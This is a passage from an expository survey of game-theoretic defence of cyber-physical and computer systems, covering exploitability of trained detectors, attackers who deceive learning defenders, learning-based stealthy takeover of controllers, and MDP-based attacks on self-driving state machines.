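| Small artificial | 6 junctions, 16 roads | 35% | 19% | 4% |
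| Larger artificial | 20 junctions, 55 roads | 24% | 11% | 34% |
| Sioux Falls | 24 junctions, 76 roads | 38% | 22% | 14% |

The third column's wording is ambiguous, but its results are compared with normal traffic. The other attacks either spread delays according to how many vehicles would use each road or added random delays to one part of the network. The other defence was a statistical detector that raises an alarm when recent travel times would be improbable in normal traffic.

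All the differences from these alternatives are statistically significant over 64 simulated episodes. But those episodes test one trained set of strategies, so they don't show how much results would vary if training were repeated. Eghtesad and colleagues say the method is not very sensitive to its random starting point, but they give no figures.

### What training can miss

The procedure would eventually reach a true equilibrium if each round found an exact best response, but reinforcement learning finds only approximate ones, so this guarantee no longer applies. *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (2026) also uses reinforcement learning to approximate best responses when defending computer networks, and speeds up training by restricting the actions that the defender considers. This restriction makes larger games practical, but the search may miss good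 responses.

Suppose a detector can watch one of three roads, and an attacker who falsifies an unwatched road causes damage of 1. If training includes attacks on only the first two roads, the detector learns to watch each of them half the time, and the average damage is 0.5. This is an equilibrium among the strategies tried in training, but an attacker who falsifies the third road causes damage of 1 every time. Watching all three roads equally would have limited the average damage to two thirds.

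When both players are neural networks, "equilibrium" means that neither player's training found a better response. This is useful evidence that the defence is strong if the training is good at finding attacks, but poor training makes the defence look stronger than it is.

The usual measure of what remains is exploitability. In a zero-sum game with defender's loss $L$, trained defence $\sigma_D$ and trained attack $\sigma_A$, one can add up what each player could still gain:

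$$\max_{\alpha} L(\sigma_D, \alpha) - \min_{\delta} L(\delta, \sigma_A).$$

Exploitability is zero at an exact equilibrium and 0.5 in the three-road example. It can't be calculated exactly in large games, so Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, hold a player's strategy fixed and use search and reinforcement learning to train a new opponent against it. Their method learned to exploit an agent of AlphaZero, a program known for its strength at chess and Go. *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) similarly trains new opponents from scratch against saved strategies. Apart from sampling error, a new opponent's gain is a lower bound on the true exploitability, because a better-trained opponent might gain more.

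Neither Algikar and colleagues nor Eghtesad and colleagues report such a test. The routing study trains new attackers during each round but doesn't report how much the last ones gained, and its final comparisons use fixed alternatives. Beating two simple attacks is weak evidence of how the detector would do against a new attacker trained to evade it.

The test would be practical because training ten attackers with different starting points and network designs would take three days on the workstation used in the study. Each attacker for Sioux Falls needs 5 million training steps, which take seven hours at about 200 steps per second. The operator should judge the detector by its performance against the most damaging attacker rather than its average performance against all ten.

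### Pretending to be someone else

A defender that learns the attacker's type from his behaviour gives him a reason to behave differently. In the guard example, suppose the defender tries several defences to see how the attacker responds, and the thief responds to each as the saboteur would. The defender concludes that it faces the saboteur and chooses the even split. The thief then attacks A and succeeds half the time, which gives him 1.5 on average instead of 0.75. The defender's loss rises from 0.25 to 0.5.

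Trying to learn the attacker's type can leave the defender worse off than not learning. When the probability of facing the thief is 0.8, a defender that keeps its original commitment loses 0.35 on average, while one that trusts its observations always concludes that it faces a saboteur and loses 0.5.

Gan and colleagues prove that in security games of this kind, it is always optimal for the attacker to lead the defender to its maximin strategy, which is best against the worst possible attacker. The defender can compute this strategy without knowing anything about the attacker, so it gains nothing from learning.

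*Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) extends the analysis to all finite Stackelberg games. The follower can make the leader learn any outcome that gives the leader at least the leader's maximin value, and can compute the necessary false payoffs in polynomial time. In one example, with suitable numbers, deception raises the follower's payoff from 0.1 to 1 and lowers the leader's from 0.9 to 0.

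The maximin value also limits the harm. Deception cannot hurt a defender that already plays the maximin strategy, as the detector in the routing game does by preparing for the most damaging attacker, whatever his goals. The virtual power plant is more exposed because it adjusts its perturbations to the profile it infers. An attacker could begin with weak false readings and switch to altering power commands once the company had adapted. He would risk detection while sending the false readings, which the guard example does not account for.

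### Making deception unprofitable

Gan and colleagues show that the defender can respond by committing in advance to how it will use what it learns. Suppose it announces that against an apparent saboteur it will guard A half the time and B only 49 percent of the time. A real saboteur would then attack B, so the thief must attack B too to keep up the pretence. He gets 0.51, less than the 0.75 he would get by being honest. The defender's loss to a real saboteur rises only from 0.50 to 0.51.

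This works only if the attacker keeps pretending. A thief who stops pretending and attacks A still gets 1.5. The defender will then know that he lied, which matters to a poacher who plans to return every week but hardly matters to someone planning a single blackout.

The best announcement may also be hard to find. Gan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games*, prove that finding even a reasonable approximation is NP-hard in general games. In their poaching example, a ranger who ignores deception gets an average utility of 0, as does one who makes the single best commitment against both types of poacher. A ranger who accounts for deception and chooses a separate response to each apparent type gets 0.2475.

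Another reply is to learn slowly. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, assume that the attacker values each round's payoff at a fraction $\gamma$ of the previous round's. If the defender waits $D$ rounds before using an observation, and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the attacker will give up at most

$$\frac{\gamma^D}{1-\gamma}$$

in the present to mislead it. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a delay of 50 rounds, this is about 0.05, so his responses are nearly honest. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the defender needs a delay of more than 750 rounds for the same effect. The method suits petty criminals better than a foreign government that is willing to wait for years.

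Albert and colleagues consider an attacker who is as patient as the defender. They prove that in randomly generated games, the probability that the leader can gain by learning approaches one as the number of follower types grows. Pricing is an exception. A well-known result is that a seller who deals repeatedly with one patient buyer can do no better than offer the same price every time, because the buyer would refuse good offers to bring the price down.

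In their proof, the leader plays the best fixed commitment until the last round and only then uses what she has learned. Suppose that imitating another type lowers the follower's payoff by 0.02 in each earlier round and raises it by at most 1 in the last. After 50 rounds, he gains nothing overall by imitating. The argument requires a group of types whose best responses to the fixed commitment differ from those of all other types. The guard example doesn't meet this condition, because the thief is indifferent between A and B when the defender guards A three quarters of the time, so he can attack B like a saboteur without lowering his payoff. With more types, such a group is more likely to exist.

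The gain may be small, though. A leader who uses what she has learned only in the last round improves her payoff only in that round. In a two-round example where the leader uses what she learns, her average payoff rises from 5.17 to 5.375, about 4 percent, and part of that comes from promising the follower a reward rather than from learning. The leader also has to know in advance how long the game will last, and an operator rarely knows how often an attacker will return.

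The defender's choice of learning algorithm also matters, because an attacker can choose a pattern of behaviour for the defender to learn, which in effect makes the defender the follower. An ordinary no-regret algorithm does about as well over time as the best single action in hindsight. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) reports that when the payoffs are known, an opponent can manipulate some of these algorithms to get more than he would by openly committing first. He can't do this to algorithms with no swap regret, a stricter standard under which the learner would not have gained by replacing every use of one action with another.

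Güçlü, Bose and Başar (2026), in *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*, measure how much damage deception does when the follower can afford only so much of it. Their leader estimates one unknown number from noisy observations of the follower's actions. The follower's budget $C_T$ limits the total squared distance between his actions and his honest responses over $T$ rounds. The leader's regret, her total loss compared with knowing the number from the start, grows in proportion to

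$$\max\{\log T,\ \min(C_T, T)\}.$$

A simple learning rule achieves this rate, and no rule can improve on it in the worst case. The loss per round soon becomes negligible without deception, but never disappears if the follower's budget grows in proportion to the number of rounds. A little deception can even help the leader if it happens to counteract a bias in her estimates. The model describes incentives such as taxes, not attacks on sensors, but it suggests that a defender should consider how much misleading behaviour an attacker can sustain.

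The defender can also predict the attacker's type from evidence the attacker doesn't control. In *Learning in Structured Stackelberg Games*, Balcan, Fragkia and Harris (2026) study a leader who predicts the follower's type from the circumstances, as a wildlife park might use the season and its camera footage to predict what kind of intruder will come next. They find the lowest regret that any learning rule can guarantee, which depends on how complicated the link between circumstances and types may be and how much the leader loses from a wrong prediction. However, they assume that followers always respond honestly and that the leader learns the true type after every round. After an attack on a power grid, investigators might take months to establish who was responsible and what the attacker wanted, if they ever did.

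## Attackers who must learn the system before they strike

The defender in the last few games knew little about the attacker, but in most of the games so far the attacker has known everything about the defence. Brown and colleagues called it prudent to assume such a well-informed attacker, while Rios Insua and colleagues called it unrealistic. How much the assumption matters depends on how fast an attacker who starts out ignorant can learn, and on whether a defence built for a well-informed attacker also works against a less informed one.

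### Learning a plant by watching it

Khojasteh, Khina and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, study an attacker who can read and replace every signal between a plant and its controller, but doesn't know exactly how the plant behaves. The plant has a single state $X_k$, such as the deviation of a temperature from its normal value, which changes at each step according to

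$$X_{k+1} = aX_k + U_k + W_k.$$

$U_k$ is the controller's command and $W_k$ is random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The number $a$ determines how much of a deviation carries over to the next step. The controller knows $a$ from long experience. The attacker knows the form of the equation and the noise variance, but not $a$.

In the learning phase, the attacker only watches. After $L$ steps he computes the estimate $\hat a$ that best fits the readings and commands he has recorded. In the takeover phase, he sends the plant his own commands and feeds the controller readings from an imitation plant,

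$$V_{k+1} = \hat a V_k + U_k + \tilde W_k,$$

where $\tilde W_k$ is invented noise of the right size. The usual protection against replayed recordings, a secret signature hidden in the commands, doesn't help here, because the imitation responds to the commands as the real plant would.

The controller checks each reading by subtracting what the true equation predicts. In normal operation only the noise is left. During a takeover $\tilde W_k + (\hat a - a)V_k$ is left, and its average square is $\sigma^2 + (\hat a - a)^2P$, where $P$ is the average square of the fake readings. An alarm sounds if this average differs from $\sigma^2$ by more than a tolerance $\delta$. Over a long test, the attacker therefore stays hidden if $\hat a$ is within $\sqrt{\delta/P}$ of the truth. If he uses least squares, the probability of this is at least

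$$1 - \frac{2}{(1+\delta/P)^{L/2}}.$$

In one simulated example, $\delta$ is 0.1 and $P$ is close to 1. The formula then gives no guarantee for fewer than 15 steps of watching, but it guarantees a 90 percent chance of deception after 64 steps and 99 percent after 113, which is about two minutes if the plant reports once a second. In the simulation, an attacker who had learned for eight steps did better than one who replayed a recording of 20 steps.

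Khojasteh and colleagues also limit what any learning method could achieve. If the attacker initially considers all values of $a$ between $-R$ and $R$ equally likely, his chance of deception is at most

$$\frac{I+1}{\log_2\!\big(R/\sqrt{\delta/P}\big)},$$

where $I$ is the information about $a$, in bits, in the signals he has recorded. This bound is loose. With the values in their example, it allows an attacker with no data at all a 69 percent chance, although a blind guess would succeed only 37 percent of the time. Once he has 0.44 bits, the bound reaches 100 percent and rules nothing out.

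This attacker is still well informed, since he sees every signal and lacks only one number. An attacker has more to learn about a larger plant, and some plants never show all their dynamics in routine operation. But in *Model-Free Generative Stealthy Attacks on Safety-Critical Vehicle Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), ud din, Bhatti and Ahmed trained an attack on normal measurements alone, without a model of the vehicle or its detector. The attack pushed a vehicle 2.51 metres out of its lane while evading five detectors.

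### Adding a signal to the commands

Khojasteh and colleagues add an extra signal to the controller's commands to hinder the attacker's learning, but this worsens control. In their main simulation, the controller normally cancels each deviation completely, so the plant strays from its target by about 1, the size of the noise. Adding a random signal with a variance of 9 raises this to about 3.2, and a variance of 16 raises it to about 4.1. They found that the attacker's success rate fell as the added signal grew, which they attribute to poorer learning.

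Rangi, Khojasteh and Franceschetti (2020) give another reason in a follow-up paper, *Learning-based attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*. Larger commands make the fake readings larger, so the same error in $\hat a$ stands out more. The defender doesn't know when a takeover will begin, so it has to keep the extra signal on all the time and accept worse control.

However, larger movements also make the plant easier to learn, as the 2018 paper warns. With least squares, the squared error in $\hat a$ is typically about $\sigma^2/(LP)$ if the plant moves as much during learning as during the takeover. Multiplying by $P$ gives the extra variance in the signal the controller receives, which is about $\sigma^2/L$ however strong the added signal is. By this calculation, the two effects cancel and the added signal shouldn't help. The reported drop would make sense if the simulated attacker couldn't see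 the added part of the commands, but in the model he can see the full commands.

Noise has one clear use, which is to hide the relationship between a controller's readings and its commands. Without noise, a controller that cancels each deviation exactly sends a command equal to $-a$ times the reading, so an attacker who knows this can calculate $a$ from a single reading and its command.

The 2018 paper's theorem supports a different kind of signal, one that shrinks the predictable part of the plant's movement so that the attacker sees little except noise. In simulations, such a signal reduced deception and raised the control cost. But the defender needs $a$ to compute the signal, while the theorem assumes that the commands don't depend on $a$. An attacker who knew how the signal was computed could work backwards from the commands to $a$, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that this signal works.

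A better detector may help the defender more than a noisier plant. Rangi and colleagues analyse a test that adds up the evidence at every step until it is strong enough, instead of comparing an average with a fixed tolerance. If the attacker's error increases the variance by just under 10 percent, the tolerance of 0.1 would never catch him, but the ideal test would be about 95 percent sure of the attack after roughly 92 steps. This test compares how well the true model and the attacker's model fit the readings, so the defender would have to estimate the attacker's model too. For a given level of confidence, the time an attacker can stay hidden grows in proportion to the time he spent learning.

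The defender can also falsify the data the attacker learns from. In *Gradient-Based Defensive Poisoning Against System Identification Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems*, Fernandes, Cecílio and colleagues (2026) train 30 neural networks to imitate a simulated electric motor and find the small changes to the motor's data that would most increase the networks' errors. They add these changes to the readings that an eavesdropper would use to train a model. The attacker's largest prediction error was typically 2.1 to 2.4 times what random noise of the same strength caused. When the attacker used a standard linear method, which the changes weren't designed for, the ratio was 8.5 to 9.1. The comparison leaves out eight models with enormous errors, all trained on random noise, so it slightly favours the designed changes.

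This defence is meant for decoy systems, because altered readings could disturb a real plant. The networks also had the same design as the attacker's. The changes repeat whenever the motor starts or stops, so an attacker who averages many starts might notice the pattern.

### An attacker who plans several moves

When a system has several learned components, an attacker may be unable to cause the outcome he wants directly, but able to move the system into a state where that outcome is easier to cause. *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems* (Choi, Alfeld and Ma, 2026) describes such a system as a state machine, a list of states with the actions that lead from one to another. Its example is a self-driving car whose states include keeping its lane, slowing down, passing, parking and being stopped. Each state relies on its own learned models to choose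 the next action.

In state $s$, the attacker tries to make the system take action $a$ and succeeds with probability $\alpha_{s,a}$. If he fails, the system takes action $b$ with its normal probability $P(b \mid s)$. The chance of moving to state $s'$ is then

$$\alpha_{s,a}\,\mathbb 1[s \xrightarrow{a} s'] + (1-\alpha_{s,a})\sum_b P(b \mid s)\,\mathbb 1[s \xrightarrow{b} s'],$$

where $\mathbb 1$ is 1 if the action leads to $s'$ and 0 otherwise. This makes the attacker's problem a Markov decision process, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current state and the action chosen there. The attacker gets a reward for reaching his target state, and the reward shrinks with each step of delay. Standard methods find the best policy, which assigns an action to every state.

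Suppose the attacker wants the car to stop. From lane keeping, he can make it slow down with probability 0.9 per attempt or start parking with probability 0.5. He can then force a stop with probability 0.1 per attempt if the car is slowing down, or 0.6 if it is parking. A failed attempt leaves the car in its current state, and each step multiplies the value of success by 0.9. The route through slowing down is worth 0.42 and the route through parking 0.69, so he should try to make the car park, although that first move is less likely to succeed. If the manufacturer improves the models used in parking so that 0.6 falls to 0.05, the parking route is worth only 0.25, and his best action in lane keeping becomes slowing the car down, even though the lane-keeping models have not changed.

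Choi and colleagues make this point with three versions of their car and provide software that computes the policies. They assume the success probabilities and report no measurements on a real system. They also note that a failed manipulation might cause some third action, a possibility their model excludes.

### What the defender would have to add

The car model solves only the follower's problem. For a Stackelberg game, the defender would need a set of possible defences $x$ and would solve

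$$\min_x V_x(s_0),$$

where $V_x(s_0)$ is the value of the attacker's best policy from the starting state. A defence might strengthen one learned model, remove a transition or add a check before a risky action. The defender would need to know what each measure costs, how far it lowers the success probabilities, and how it affects normal operation.

In the example, improving the models used while slowing down doesn't help at first, because the attacker attacks during parking instead. Improving the parking models cuts the attacker's value from 0.69 to 0.42, but improving them further doesn't lower it any more. A manufacturer who tested each component separately wouldn't learn this.

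In the model as it stands, the attacker can repeat failed attempts without risk, and in the example he would be certain to succeed eventually. A simple remedy is to assume that the defender catches him with probability 0.1 at each step. The calculation stays the same, but 0.69 becomes his probability of reaching the target before he is caught. An attacker who had to learn the success probabilities by trial and error would also face that risk while learning.

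### When the attacker can't see the defence

*Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* models both an intruder and a defender. The intruder is already inside a computer network, at a place unknown to the defender, and moves from one compromised component to the next towards a target. The defender protects a fixed number of components and returns at random times. In the experiments, the intruder averages two moves between the defender's visits, so he has time for at least $n$ moves with probability $(2/3)^n$, or 44 percent for two moves and 13 percent for five. A protected component always detects him. Because the game is zero-sum and protection blocks a component, the defender can find the best visible defence with a mixed-integer program.

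This example compares attackers who know different amounts about the system. Two short routes lead to the target, one through component B and the other through C, and each succeeds with probability 0.80 if unprotected. A longer route through D and E succeeds with probability 0.35. The defender can protect one component. The table gives the attacker's chance of success against the defences in the paper and against one added here, in which the defender tosses a coin to choose which component to protect.

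| Defence | Intruder sees the protected component | Intruder always goes through B | Intruder chooses B or C by coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect B | 0.80 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Protect C | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Protect D or E | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Protect B or C by coin toss | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

If the intruder can see which component is protected, they achieve 0.80 whatever the defender chooses. Protecting B and protecting D therefore score the same in the full-knowledge game, although protecting D is useless against any sensible intruder. The paper compares this 0.80 with 0.60, the average for an intruder who always goes through B when the defender protects each of the four components equally often. If the defender instead chooses between B and C by a secret coin toss, the intruder achieves only 0.40, even if they know the odds. The paper excludes random defences on the grounds that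 network administrators need clear instructions.

The experiments show that how much the attacker's knowledge matters depends on the layout of the network. On the 16-node attack graph of a mobile warehouse robot, where most routes pass through a few bottlenecks, the best defence placement was the same whether the attacker saw the defence, knew nothing about it or had uncertain beliefs about it. On Unguard, a deliberately insecure web application with 33 nodes and four largely separate lines of attack, the three assumptions led to different placements. Against an attacker with uncertain beliefs, the placement designed for a fully informed attacker did worse than one designed for an attacker with uncertain beliefs.

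The blind attacker in these tests is also unusually predictable. He assumes that every possible defence is equally likely, so the defender, who knows this, can work out his route. A tailored defence benefits from that prediction as well as from the attacker's ignorance. Tailoring can backfire if the prediction is wrong, as it did in the control-network game with limited reasoning.

### Whether full knowledge is the worst case

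Assuming that the attacker has full knowledge is a safe worst case in a zero-sum game, but not always when the attacker wants something other than the defender's loss. Korzhyk and colleagues give an example in which this assumption leads the defender to guard the wrong places. In it, a guard can protect either both A and B or both C and D.

| Target | Defender's payoff, guarded / unguarded | Attacker's payoff, guarded / unguarded |
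|---|---|---|
| A | 10 / 9 | 2 / 5 |
| B | -2 / -3 | 3 / 4 |
| C or D | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 |

The defender would much rather be attacked at A than at B. Against an attacker who can observe the probability that each target is guarded, the defender's best commitment is to have the guard spend only half the time at A and B. The attacker then expects 3.5 from either target, and under strong tie-breaking he chooses A, which gives the defender 9.5. The guard spends the other half of the time at C and D, which nobody wants to attack, just to keep A attractive.

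An attacker who can't see the odds may expect the guard to be at A and B all the time, which makes B his best target. The defender then gets -2.5 instead of the 9.5 it planned for. It would have got -2 by guarding A and B constantly. The problem disappears if the guard can protect B without A. An operator who can switch sensors on only in fixed groups could face the same restriction.

Whether an operator can rely on the attacker's ignorance depends on how long the secret lasts. A plant's dynamics stay the same for years, and an eavesdropper may need only minutes of data to learn simple ones, so a defence of the plant should assume that the attacker knows them. The attacker can't predict a fresh random draw, because past observations show only the odds. For secrets that last longer than a single draw but not as long as the plant's dynamics, the operator can compute the best defence with and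 without an informed attacker. If the two defences agree, as they did for the warehouse robot, the choice of assumption doesn't matter. If they differ, the operator should check how each performs when its assumption is wrong before giving up the protection of the worst-case design.
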